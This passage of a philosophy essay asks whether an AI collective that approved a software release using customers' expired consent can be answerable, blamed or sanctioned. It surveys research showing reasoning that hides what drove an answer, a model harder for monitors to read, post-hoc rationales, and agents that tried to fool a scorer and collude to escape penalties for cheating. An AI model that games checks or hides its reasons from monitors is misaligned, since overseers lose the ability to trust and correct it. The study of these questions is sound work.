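If the members' written reasons aren't the ones they acted on, the log doesn't show why they acted. Researchers have tested for this mismatch mostly in single models. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Researchers call this reasoning, or a later explanation, faithful if it matches what drove the output.

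One way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Another method is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers tried this with DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the checking agents behaved similarly, the log might record a suspicious instruction but omit a helpful suggestion from the product manager.

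*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives evidence on the other side. Models explained their own behaviour, and other models, called predictors, guessed what the first ones would do. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' wrong guesses. Chains of thought gave the same overall result as explanations written for users. So they contained information about how the models decide, although most of the wrong guesses remained wrong.

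This kind of evidence suits answerability quite well, because a reason that guided the release should help us predict what the collective does next. It doesn't prove that the model acted for that reason, however, since a description of a habit can also predict future behaviour. For example, knowing that a man smokes every evening helps us predict that he will smoke tonight, but it doesn't explain why he smokes.

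The largest developers still rely on reading chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the experiments. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests the researchers changed something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change had influenced Astra's answer.

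Monitors that saw only Astra's chains of thought did worse than they had with Sol, mostly because Astra's were shorter and sometimes almost empty. This makes Astra's reasons harder to find but doesn't make them false. In two sets of tests, the gap remained even for chains of thought of equal length. In these tests, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In the set with health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. Someone who wants to know why a model acted may therefore need to read both its chain of thought and its final answer.

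OpenAI also measured how well models can shape their reasoning on request, for example by writing it all in lowercase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When researchers gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

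These results don't show that Astra hides its reasons in everyday work. In the tests of evasion, the researchers mostly instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Answering the trivia question probably required memory but no reasoning. But some of a checking agent's decisions are equally easy, and for those the reasons in the log may have little connection with the vote.

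Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit a model's explanations of itself. Asking a model to explain a decision can change that decision, and the model may answer differently each time, so a single run proves little. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that scores also vary with the classifier researchers use to judge the reasoning. A figure such as 94.6% is therefore best read as a result for one model under one test.

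### From one model to a collective

A collective inherits these problems from its members, but they cast doubt only on the reasons behind each finding, because the premise vote still ties the release to the two findings. Discussion can also introduce errors that no model would make alone, since members read one another's explanations and act on them.

*TriEx* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of whether interacting agents give faithful explanations. It had LLM agents play a betting game and explain their decisions as they went. It then checked each explanation against the action and against facts about the game, such as the agent's chance of winning, using fixed rules and a separate judge that saw the whole decision. As play became more complex, the explanations became less faithful, and after-the-fact rationalisation rose sharply. Some of what looks like rationalisation may be honest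 error, because an agent might contradict the odds after miscalculating them. Even so, the finding is worrying for collectives, because people tend to use them for complicated work.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) shows how explanations written after a decision can enter a group's shared record. It reports 144,356 decisions by honest agents in populations of LLM agents. Agents could see one another's rationales in some runs but not in others. The software sampled each agent's action from the model's probabilities, separately from the written rationale, so the action could conflict with the answer the rationale argued for. When that happened, the software discarded the rationale. If other agents were going to see a rationale, the model then tried to write a new one to fit the action.

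| | Rationales visible to others | Rationales hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Action differed from the one argued for | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| New rationale written to fit the action | 11.0% | 0% |
| No rationale in the end | 16.2% | 3.3% |

When rationales were visible, roughly one decision in nine therefore reached the other agents with an explanation that the model had written after acting. Those agents had no way to tell that it was written afterwards. The researchers point out that the conflicts arose from how their software worked, so the figures don't tell us how often other collectives produce such explanations. But an engineer could easily build the same feature into a real system, and every entry in its log would look like a reason, including those written after the action.

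Agreement between members may also mean less than it would among people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human discussion groups with groups of agents, in which each agent started from the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. The researchers tuned the simulation on 400 groups and tested it on another 100. Only 0.2% of the agents took no active part in the discussion, compared with 20.1% of the humans, and the groups of agents reached full consensus far more often than the human groups did. If the standing collective told the customer that all its members had come to accept a reason, she should give that less weight than if a human committee had said the same.

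None of these experiments tests the reasons a group gives as a group. Researchers could do that by changing the facts in a collective's stated reason and checking whether the collective decides differently, as the company could with its five-minute consent requests.

### People invent reasons too

Someone might object that this standard is too high even for people, since we still consider people answerable despite Haidt's finding that they invent justifications.

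Pettit's account of avowal explains part of this. If someone asks whether you believe that a bridge is safe, you usually answer by thinking about the bridge, not by inspecting your mind. Your answer commits you to a view, even if you had none before they asked. People can therefore answer for themselves without much insight into their own psychology. A collective might do the same if it considered the customer's objection, settled on a position and kept to it.

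But the customer asked about something that has already happened. If the collective now decides that the security fix would have justified the release, it tells her what it is prepared to defend today, and may be bound by in future, but not what it took to justify using her records at the time. Similarly, if a man insults his brother in a temper and later thinks of a good reason for it, the reason may persuade us that the insult was deserved, but it wasn't his reason. We know that people do this, and we still expect them to give their real reasons. The objection shows that an agent that sometimes invents reasons can still be answerable, but an invented reason doesn't answer the customer's question.

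People are also easier to question than collectives in some ways and harder in others. The man's brother has known him for thirty years and can often tell when he is making something up, while the customer has no such history with the collective. But nobody can put the man back in his temper and change one detail to see whether he would still have been rude. The company can do roughly that with its agents if it has kept the models and the records.

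### Whether language models respond to reasons at all

Some philosophers would reject the whole inquiry because they think language models can't act for reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model only maps inputs to probable outputs, and that any meaning in its words comes from us. On this view, moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments and regards its acts as its own. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems built by optimisation, including language models trained on human ratings. It argues that norms can't govern such systems, so the people who deploy them should treat them as sophisticated instruments. Its example is a group of lawyers who relied on a model as if it could give testimony, assuming that it checked its evidence before asserting anything.

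Another version of scepticism starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim is a move in a social practice in which people keep score of what they and others are committed to and entitled to say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that we assess what a model writes, but the model doesn't keep score of our commitments or its own. Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) discusses an article that likewise denies that current models genuinely understand language.

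*Against Coercion* disagrees, arguing that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. Its standard is what an agent would do if the reasons were different, which we can test. If A would vote no on learning that a customer had withdrawn her consent, but would still vote yes if the request were merely reworded, then A is responding to the customer's consent.

Keshet's point about sampling fits the software in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, which drew the action separately from the argument. It has less force against the release decision, where A writes its reasons before its vote, so the reasons can change the probabilities of each vote. A process can involve chance and still respond to reasons. Pettit allows that a misfiring in the brain may ultimately explain why a person fails to act on a good reason, and he still holds her responsible if she had the general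 capacity to respond.

The sceptics can reply that A's votes would then accord with reasons without A acting for those reasons, just as a well-made lock opens for the right key without seeing any reason to open. The two sides start from different theories about whether acting for reasons requires something more, such as consciousness. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which experiments on faithfulness are unlikely to resolve.

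Scepticism about the members doesn't automatically apply to the collective, since a group can have properties that its members lack. The standing collective has a written record of what it has accepted, and its members consult the record to work out what they should accept next. This is closer to Brandom's scorekeeping than anything a single model does in one short conversation. But someone has to understand the record. Pettit's corporations can respond to reasons because their members adjust their own thinking when the group needs them to. If A, B and C can't recognise the customer's objection as a reason, no other part of the collective can do it for them.

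The company could add an employee to the collective who reads customers' objections and reopens the vote when she finds one convincing. Even someone sceptical about machines could then accept that the collective responds to reasons, because it does so through her. He might still say that the answer comes from the employee and not from the collective, and he would be right if the other members simply deferred to her. But if her objections had to win a vote and the result bound her as well as the others, she would be much like an ordinary committee member, and the collective's answer could differ from her own.

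## Accountability: whether an AI collective can be blamed or sanctioned

Suppose the standing collective answers the customer fully. Its members vote on her objection, withdraw the old reason about delay and promise to get fresh consent in future. She may believe them and still be angry that the collective used her records, and she may want it sanctioned. If the collective is accountable, her anger is fitting, but sanctioning it would be a further step.

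### Blame as a conversation

The philosopher Michael McKenna compares blame to a conversation. How we treat other people carries a meaning, as a remark does. Someone who blames us is replying, often angrily, and we can reply in turn by apologising, explaining ourselves or denying the charge. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, reports McKenna's view that the ability to make moral demands goes with the ability to respect them, because the parties to a conversation have to understand each other. A customer can shout at a jammed printer, but the printer can't understand her shouting as a reply.

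Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm use a similar idea in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* to work out what would make a corporation a moral agent. Other people must be able to form reactive attitudes towards it and start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes, and it must recognise their authority to make claims on it. This last requirement comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It rules out people such as psychopaths, who can discuss their conduct but, on some accounts, aren't moved by moral considerations.

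Morrison and colleagues' main example is United Airlines. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a United flight. The airline first tried to blame him, then apologised after a public outcry. Morrison and colleagues find it striking that the denial triggered so much of the outrage. People treated the airline as if it had given an insulting answer to a fair complaint. This shows how naturally we talk to corporations as partners in a conversation, but they take no position on whether any corporation meets their conditions.

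An AI collective seems well placed to hold a dialogue, since its members can write a fluent reply to almost any message. Recognising authority is harder. Suppose the customer withdraws her consent without giving a reason. If the collective recognises her authority, it will stop because the decision is hers. If it treats her message only as evidence about what would be best, it might conclude that she is being unreasonable and carry on. Stopping is correct, but it does not show that the collective recognises her authority, since a web form can also delete her records when she ticks a box. The company would learn more from how the collective treats claims that nobody wrote into its rules, such as a request to leave her late husband's records alone as well.

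### Whether a group can care about anyone

Christopher Thompson argued in a 2018 article that groups lack the capacity for guilt, which blame requires if it is to work as a conversation. On his view, as Piovarchy sets it out, guilt and resentment are responses to the same wrong from the perspectives of the wrongdoer and the victim. Blame serves to bring the wrongdoer's understanding of the wrong into line with the victim's by making him feel guilty. A group can believe that it has broken a norm and want to make amends, but victims also want the wrongdoer to care.

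Thompson thinks that caring, like guilt and resentment, has a person as its object, whereas a group's attitudes have only propositions as their objects. The release decision shows why someone might think so. The three agents can vote on whether the release wronged the customer, but they can vote only on propositions about her, so the collective could accept many truths about her and still have no attitude towards her. Thompson concludes that groups are outside the moral community and that we can only take Strawson's objective attitude towards them.

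One reply is that caring about people may be no more than valuing them and acting accordingly. A company might buy safety equipment for its workers even though this reduces its long-term profits. Thompson could say that the company values a state of affairs, its workers' safety, and not a person. But much human care is like this too. Someone who gives money after a flood may want the victims to have shelter without having any particular victim in mind.

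Piovarchy also disputes Thompson's account of what blame is for. People's anger at companies often does subside when the companies apologise, repair the damage and show that they have changed. Even if only guilt would end our anger, that wouldn't show that a capacity for guilt is what makes anger appropriate. A man may feel terrible while betraying his friend and understand exactly what he is doing. If blame were only a way of producing that understanding, blaming him would be pointless, yet the friend can obviously blame him.

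### What guilt does

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, are willing to assume that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, but argue that some corporations have states that serve the same functions. They describe mental states by their function, identify the functions that agency requires, and argue that a corporation's organisation can perform them. They apply this method first to beliefs, desires and intentions, and then to emotions. They call the corporate states "moral equivalents" of guilt and indignation, which leaves open whether human guilt involves something more.

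Indignation starts from the belief that someone is to blame for something bad because he showed ill will or too little regard for others. It keeps our attention on his fault and disposes us to rebuke, avoid or punish him. It tends to ease when he expresses guilt and is willing to change, and to grow when he is unwilling. Guilt is the wrongdoer's counterpart to indignation. It keeps his attention on what he did and disposes him to accept harsh treatment, compensate the victims and change his ways. Both emotions are at least partly non-strategic. A guilty person, for example, apologises because he did wrong and not just to help his reputation.

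Björnsson and Hess think corporations are most likely to have trouble with two of these functions: guilt motivates us directly, and moral emotions help us notice what matters. They quote the philosopher Paul Russell, who compares people without moral feeling to people who cannot feel fear. A man without fear can learn from books that a cliff edge is dangerous, but he has to remember to think about it.

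Their example is Acme, a manufacturer of industrial chemicals committed to both profit and environmental responsibility. Acme starts making steel additives, and a competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting the river beside its plant. A quick investigation suggests that the accusation has merit. The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes associated with the river, and begins the expensive work of assessing the pollution in order to clean it up.

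No individual in the company needs to feel guilty for this to happen. Many employees may privately think the accusation is false and still carry out the new policy, just as they might develop a product they expect to fail. Others may become more careful about the environment without deciding to, and if their colleagues encourage them, care can become a norm. Acme can also apologise without calculating the benefits. It may have adopted its rule about taking responsibility partly to protect its image, but it now applies the rule because it believes it did harm. Acme uses promotions, penalties and policies to keep its staff focused on the wrong it did, just as it uses them to keep staff focused on profit.

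The consultant finds that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to escape blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, and its proposals grow harsher as B-Corp denies everything. Björnsson and Hess regard Acme's response as the equivalent of indignation.

Björnsson and Hess reject the objection that guilt has to hurt because an indignant person partly wants the wrongdoer to suffer. They add that pain matters here because it disrupts the agent and because the agent wants to avoid it, and that corporate guilt has both features. A company that is trying to change its values will come into conflict with habits and plans based on the old ones, and it has reason to want to avoid that conflict.

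Björnsson and Hess conclude that if arguments of this kind show that corporations have their own beliefs and goals, they also show that corporations can have equivalents of guilt and indignation. Their conclusion also depends on claims about how actual corporations work, for which they cite business cases but offer no defense of their own. A reader who finds the idea of a guilty company absurd can therefore conclude that companies are not agents in their own right. Similarly, the standing collective plausibly meets List's conditions for agency, but anyone who doubts that it is an agent has no reason to accept that it can have an equivalent of guilt.

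### Objections about feeling

Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, thinks that Acme's response is too mechanical to count as making amends. If Acme apologises for harm only because its policies require it, it has accepted only causal responsibility, as under a rule that polluters pay. She compares this to a robot dealing with workplace bullying. She grants that such policies may be enough when everyone already agrees on what a wrongdoer should do. They fail when people confront an organisation with a kind of wrong it hasn't recognised before, such as a new form of online bullying, because someone then has to understand the complaint and be moved by it.

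Björnsson and Hess might reply that, on their account, a company's commitments aren't confined to its written policies and can also grow out of unplanned changes in how its members behave. But this reply depends on the members having the sensitivity Hormio has in mind.

*Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (LeBar, 2019) gives an example of what that sensitivity can add. During the Second World War, James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, had to work in a copper mine run by Mitsubishi. The company allowed the prisoners two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a general apology to prisoners of war and many other people, and Murphy was among the former prisoners who walked out. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met him privately. They apologised for specific mistreatment, including the lack of food, water and medical care,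 and then stood and bowed to him. Murphy said he hadn't expected "so much feeling to be put into it".

None of the seven apologised for anything he had personally done to Murphy. Still, LeBar thinks the remorse was theirs and Mitsubishi had none of its own. He doubts that a functional equivalent of remorse could have satisfied Murphy, because it mattered to Murphy, in part, that the people in front of him felt remorse. This is good evidence about what makes an apology succeed, but weaker evidence about whom we may blame. Murphy was presumably right to resent Mitsubishi in 2014, before anybody there had shown him remorse, and would have been right to keep resenting it if nobody ever had.

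### The zombie objection

Many philosophers suspect that corporations lack consciousness. *Zombies Incorporated* compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically just like us but without experiences. On this view, a corporation only mimics an agent.

*Zombies Incorporated* defends the comparison by appealing to common sense about how we may treat corporations. A man who drives an extremely polluting car and spreads misinformation about climate change may deserve our anger, but it would be monstrous to kill or mutilate him for it. If an energy company does the same amount of damage and spreads the same misinformation, a government may properly shut it down or break it up. In a second case, a president has to settle a wage dispute, and a ruling for the workers would satisfy their desires exactly as much as a ruling for the employers would satisfy the companies' desires. If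 there are no other important consequences, most of us think she should side with the workers. The paper argues that we owe real agents a kind of concern that we don't owe to corporations, and that the best explanation is that corporations have no experiences.

This argument concerns what we owe to corporations, so it doesn't directly show that we can't blame them. *Zombies Incorporated* allows that a corporation might have whatever abilities blame requires, though it doubts that many do. To show that blame is unfitting, we would need a further premise, such as that blaming someone means thinking he deserves to feel the pain of guilt. Nobody can deserve to feel something he can't feel. Björnsson and Hess reject this view of blame, and they challenge the sceptic to say what the feeling would add once a corporation notices its wrongs, responds to them for the right reasons and is disrupted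 by them.

Piovarchy draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that a group can't suffer. Philosophers who, like Watson, require control worry that blame without it is unfair to the person blamed. This worry has much less force for a group that can't suffer, so we may need less to justify blaming it. The disagreement is over what blame is for. Blaming an agent without consciousness is pointless if the aim is to make the wrongdoer feel bad. But if the aim is to object to what the wrongdoer did, consciousness may matter only to how careful we have to be when we blame.

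### ACME and Wonka

Piovarchy argues for an attributionist view with two imaginary companies. ACME destroys the forest around a village in the Amazon, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. Its founders designed its decision procedure so that the company cannot count environmental harm as a reason or give up profit to prevent it. Wonka poisons a river, but only because it doesn't understand what its waste does and has no reason to think it should check.

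On List and Pettit's conditions, ACME seems to have an excuse, since its rules stop it from making the relevant judgment or from choosing differently. Piovarchy finds this hard to believe. Wonka's plea of ignorance is a real excuse. The villagers, however, would have no reason to be less angry if ACME told them that it was sorry about their water but had been unable to consider the harm, because its inability to consider them is much of what they object to.

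He explains the difference by what each company's act expresses. ACME knows that the poison will harm the villagers and dumps it anyway, so it treats their harm as no reason to stop. Wonka makes no such judgment. The villagers blame ACME for poisoning them, not for a defect in its constitution, so tracing its guilt back to an earlier decision, when somebody could still have designed it differently, would not explain their blame.

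Piovarchy, following other attributionists, regards blame as protest. ACME's wrong implied that the villagers don't matter, and by blaming ACME they deny this, both to ACME and to anyone else listening. A protest can be worthwhile even if its target ignores it or already agrees with it. So the villagers can blame ACME even if it has no complaints department, and they can leave without waiting for an answer. In a conversation, by contrast, it matters very much whether the other party can reply.

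The standing collective resembles ACME more than Wonka. A and C knew that the customers' consent had expired and wrote that asking again would cause delay, which suggests that the customers' say over their records counted for very little. If the database had wrongly listed the consent as current, the collective would have had Wonka's excuse. The majority was narrow, and Piovarchy thinks that an act with less support among a group's members is often less attributable to the group and so less blameworthy. But he also thinks that a procedure that regularly produces bad decisions against the members' wishes can reveal a bias in the group itself. The premise vote released the software although most of the members opposed the release. If that happened often, customers would have more reason to object to the collective, though less reason to object to B and C.

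A difficulty with ACME becomes worse when we turn to machines. A program that plans routes for lorries might receive data on how many people each route will wake at night, but its designers might have given this data a weight of zero. In a sense the program has the information and treats it as no reason to take another road. Surely nobody should resent it. Piovarchy can say that the program has no judgments, because it can only calculate with the weights it has and can't consider what is worthwhile. But ACME didn't choose its weights either. The more firmly its founders fixed its disregard for the villagers, the more ACME resembles the route planner, and the more natural it is to blame the founders.

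The standing collective avoids this problem better than ACME does, because it settled on the low weight for the customers' wishes itself.

### A collective with no human members

Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme can stay alert to its wrongs by hiring people with a good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, or by giving such people more authority. McKenna doubted that real corporations respond to a wide enough range of reasons, and Björnsson and Hess replied that a corporation can make rich use of human thinking and still think for itself. The three checking agents can perform many of the same functions as Acme, but unlike Acme, they have no members who can supply an understanding of responsibility and guilt.

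| What guilt does | In Acme | In the standing collective |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the fault | The board votes that Acme is responsible | The members vote that the release wronged the customers, and log the result |
| Keeps attention on it | Reprimands, a consultant, staff with a sense for moral trouble | A log entry that members read before each later case |
| Accepts costs | Donations and the expense of dealing with the pollution | It has no money, but it could give up its authority to approve releases |
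| Changes conduct | Greater care becomes the norm | Later votes refuse expired consent |
| Acts without calculating | Acme's position is that those who do harm should make up for it | The members would do the same if no manager were watching |

The company could test the last row, and nothing in the table requires a human being. But the table describes how a collective responds to a wrong it has already recognised, and Hormio's objection concerns how it comes to recognise one. She holds that if none of a collective's members were moral agents, the collective couldn't even be what she calls a moral actor, something that can take moral positions of its own and that we can hold fully responsible. The members' ability to see new moral problems stops the group's positions from becoming outdated. She compares such a collective to a stone with a message on it. The stone displays a moral position,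 but anyone who disagrees with it "gets nowhere", whereas disagreeing with a corporation can start a debate.

Storrs-Fox reaches a similar conclusion in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. A dog that dirties the carpet isn't guilty, because it doesn't understand moral matters. A company does understand them, through the people in it. Replacing some of these people with AI agents needn't remove the company's moral understanding, but he argues that a mixed group is culpable for an act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires people in the right places. An employee who checks the collective's spelling wouldn't be enough. If he is right that AI systems have no moral understanding, the collective of A, B and C isn't culpable for anything.

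Language models do have an indirect human source, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about consent, betrayal and apology. Suppose the next set of records contains the new addresses of people who have fled violent partners. The tests pass and the consent is valid, but the software will show the addresses to other members of the same household account. B might well notice this and explain why it is dreadful. It would then be strange to deny that the collective can recognise a new moral problem. But the ballot covers only tests and authorisation, so the collective might release the software anyway. The company could fix this design fault by letting any member stop a release to raise a new objection.

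So a collective without people is more likely to lack moral feeling than moral knowledge. Hormio requires members who feel the pull of moral reasons as well as understand them, and B's excellent paragraph doesn't show that B feels anything. Hormio notes that the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes current AI systems as "moral zombies", which can affect the world morally but aren't sentient. She suggests that AI might become a moral actor as it grows more sophisticated. To fit with what she says about members, this would presumably require the AI members to become moral agents themselves.

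LeBar's objection applies with more force to A than it did to Mitsubishi. If A wrote the customer a moving apology, she would have no executives to look at while she read it. Managers from the company could come and bow, but they would be expressing the company's remorse, or their own. LeBar discusses Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who seems capable of something like remorse although he is made of silicon. LeBar accepts that an artificial equivalent may therefore be possible, but he thinks we don't yet understand what it would be.

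The zombie objection is also stronger against AI collectives in one respect. Stephanie Collins has argued that a corporation can have moral emotions that it experiences through its members, but a collective whose members experience nothing can't have emotions in this way. In another respect the objection is weaker. Bryce Huebner thought that existing human groups were unlikely to be conscious, partly because consciousness may need faster connections than people can have with one another. AI agents can exchange information much faster than people can, although a message board is still far from the unity of a brain. The appeal to common sense may also be less convincing, because our views about shutting down companies rest on long experience with companies, and we have had very little experience with AI collectives.

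Thompson's argument isn't affected, because he thinks a group can't care about people even if all its members do. Anyone who accepts his argument should exempt both the collective and Acme. Piovarchy's replies to it are also available here to anyone who agrees with them.

The absence of human members weakens attributionism the least, because it requires only that the group judge what counts as a reason, not that its members feel anything. The collective's treatment of expired consent may be such a judgment, unless the sceptics are right that language models make no judgments. If it is, customers could fittingly protest against the collective even though it has no human members to hear them. But this would be blame in a thinner sense than Shoemaker's, since he holds that anger aims at making its target appreciate what it did.

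### Punishment, deterrence and correction

Suppose the company now bars the collective from approving releases for a month. It could have three reasons. It might want to punish the collective, imposing a burden in order to condemn the release. It might want to deter the collective and others like it by making them expect to lose something if they do this again. Or it might want to correct the collective, suspending it only to prevent further harm while engineers retrain its members.

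The same suspension can serve to correct, deter or punish, and the company's purpose affects when it would end the suspension. If an engineer discovers on the first morning that a routine update has already removed the leniency, a company that wanted only correction has no reason to continue. A company that wanted deterrence might continue if other collectives will read about the case and behave better. A company that wanted punishment still has its original reason, because the collective still released the records.

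Correction is a precaution rather than a burden imposed because of a wrong, so it isn't strictly a sanction. We can retrain an AI collective without first showing that it is accountable, just as we can close an unsafe bridge without blaming it. Forcibly changing a person's character, however, fails to respect them as someone who can make up their own mind, even if everyone benefits. If *Zombies Incorporated* is right, we owe corporations no such respect, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI collective without experiences.

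### What a sanction needs

An AI collective, whether standing or temporary, can be punished only if it still exists, has something to lose and can understand why it is losing it.

| | Standing collective | Temporary collective |
|---|---|---|
| Does it last? | Its charter and log survive changes of member | The script deleted it before the first complaint |
| Does it have something to lose? | Its authority, its computing time and perhaps its log | Almost nothing, since the script would have deleted it anyway |
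| Can it grasp why? | It can read the complaint and discuss it | It could only have read a warning beforehand |

A group can outlast its members. Mitsubishi was still a fitting target for Murphy's complaint seventy years later, though its executives by then had had nothing to do with the mine. Similarly, the company could replace A, B and C and still have the same collective that released the records, as long as the new members took up the charter and log and continued its work.

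But the company can also copy the collective, which nobody can do to Mitsubishi. Suppose that the day after the release it starts a second set of agents with the same charter and log to handle another product. Both groups remember releasing the records, in whatever sense the first one does. Both have the bad practice, so both need retraining, but it is harder to decide which to punish. If the company suspends both, it imposes two burdens for one wrong, and if it suspends only the original, it exempts a group with the same past and commitments. When a company splits in two, lawyers can settle which half takes on the old debts, but a rule of that kind wouldn't determine which group of agents deserves punishment.

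The company could also erase the log before the suspension began, so that the collective would lose its authority for a month without any record of why. This might still keep customers safe, but it would be an odd way to condemn anyone. If we punished a woman for something and then wiped her memory of it, she could only experience the punishment as bad luck.

Whether the collective has anything to lose depends on what counts as a loss. Its charter gives it the purpose of vetting releases, and a suspension frustrates that purpose. Someone who thinks that satisfying an agent's desires is good for it could count this as a harm. Piovarchy thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels, so he wouldn't count it as a harm, or at least not as one like pain. On Björnsson and Hess's account, the disruption might count as a loss, because having to reopen nine precedents and work out which later decisions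 had relied on them would put the collective in something like the internal conflict they describe. But this would be a burden only if the collective was disposed to avoid it, and a group that reopened old cases as readily as it handled new ones would lose nothing by having to do so.

In practice, much of the harm would fall on other people. Releases would slow down, so the company would lose money and customers would wait longer for software repairs. Similarly, when a court fines a corporation, its employees can lose their bonuses. An AI collective has no innocent employees apart from B, who was right about the authorisation and would be suspended with the others. But if B has no experiences, the injustice to B may not amount to much. If the company will lose money in any case, it may be more honest to fine it directly.

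### Why a penalty that works doesn't show that blame fits

Deterrence requires less of its target than punishment does, because the agent need only expect a loss and act to avoid it. A threat in the instruction could influence even the temporary collective, but a threat to delete the agents afterwards would give them no reason to comply, since the script deletes them anyway.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that threats may work badly on AI agents even when agents take them seriously. The agents on the message board expected a penalty for cheating, and instead of stopping they tried to fool the scorer they thought would impose it. Some also gave up their own runs to help the others, so the threat of being shut down might not have deterred them much.

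Very simple systems can respond reliably to penalties. In the pollution simulation from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, countries that followed the median vote responded predictably when something like a tax weakened their citizens' preference for pollution. It doesn't follow that these countries deserved the tax, or that it would make sense to resent them for the pollution.

With language models, it would be harder to tell why the threat of a sanction worked. Suppose the company announces that the collective will lose its authority for a week whenever it accepts expired consent, and the collective goes from refusing such consent in one case out of ten to refusing it in nine. The members might be trying to avoid the loss, or they might be obeying the announcement because it sounds like an order. They might also have inferred from it that customers care more about consent than they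 had thought, and changed their view of what customers are owed.

The company could roughly tell these apart with three tests. First, it could announce an equally severe penalty for something harmless, such as approving releases on a Tuesday. If the collective avoided Tuesdays just as carefully, it would be responding to the threat or the tone rather than to anything about the customers. Second, the company could tell the collective that inspectors will check only half of the releases. If expired consent reappeared in the unchecked half, the collective had been avoiding the loss. Third, the company could explain the customers' complaint without mentioning a penalty. If refusals rose as much as before, the penalty was unnecessary, and the company would have learned something about how the collective responds to reasons.

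Even the best of these results wouldn't show that anger at the collective is fitting. Morrison and colleagues give the example of John, who thinks people would respond usefully if he resented Jane, but knows that her severe cognitive impairment exempts her from responsibility. Following Darwall, they say that whatever John feels isn't resentment, because the usefulness of resentment is the wrong kind of reason for it. He can act as though he holds her responsible, but the benefits can't make her responsible, any more than the benefits of believing in God can make God exist.

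*Zombies Incorporated* defends this kind of pretended blame for corporations and calls it "bluffing". Adults bluff in this way when they tell a small boy it was his own fault for eating a sweet he couldn't resist, because they want him to resist the next one. Similarly, if people blame a company loudly enough, its managers may set up an office to review its mistakes, and the company may come to resemble a real moral agent. For the same reason, Björnsson and Hess also think it can make strategic sense to blame a company that lacks the right mechanisms.

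A bluff works on a company because people inside it feel the pressure. If the customers denounced the three checking agents in the newspapers, A, B and C might never read the articles. But the product manager and the company's directors would, and one of them might add a question about customers to the ballot. The campaign would then have worked by influencing the people who could change the collective.

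## Whether a collective can be answerable without being open to blame

The customer got an answer, and the members of the standing collective changed their practice because of her objection. Perhaps she can't reasonably want more from the collective, and her anger at it is a mistake. The argument for that view has four premises.

1. An agent is answerable for an act if the act came from its own judgments about reasons and it can defend those judgments or give them up.
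2. An agent is a fit target of blame only if it also has a further capacity, such as the capacity to feel what its act was like for the person it wronged.
3. An AI collective could have judgments of its own and be able to defend them or give them up.
4. The same collective could lack the further capacity.
5. So an AI collective could be answerable for an act without being a fit target of blame for it.

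The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 1 and 2 are philosophical claims about what answering and blame require, and no experiment on AI systems could settle them. Premise 3 is mostly about the systems. Engineers can test whether a collective's stated reasons guide its votes and whether a good objection changes them, as the four conditions on answerability require. But the premise also assumes that language models can act for reasons, which some philosophers deny. Premise 4 depends on whether the collective has feelings, and there is no agreed test for that.

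Premises 3 and 4 concern only what a collective could be like, so one well-designed example would make both true, even if most collectives now running can't defend anything they do.

Philosophers disagree mostly about premise 2. Smith rejects it because she thinks an answerable agent already has everything that resentment presupposes. Piovarchy rejects it because he thinks blame is a protest against a judgment and needn't get through to whoever made the judgment. The fullest defence of the premise concerns corporations.

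### The oil spill

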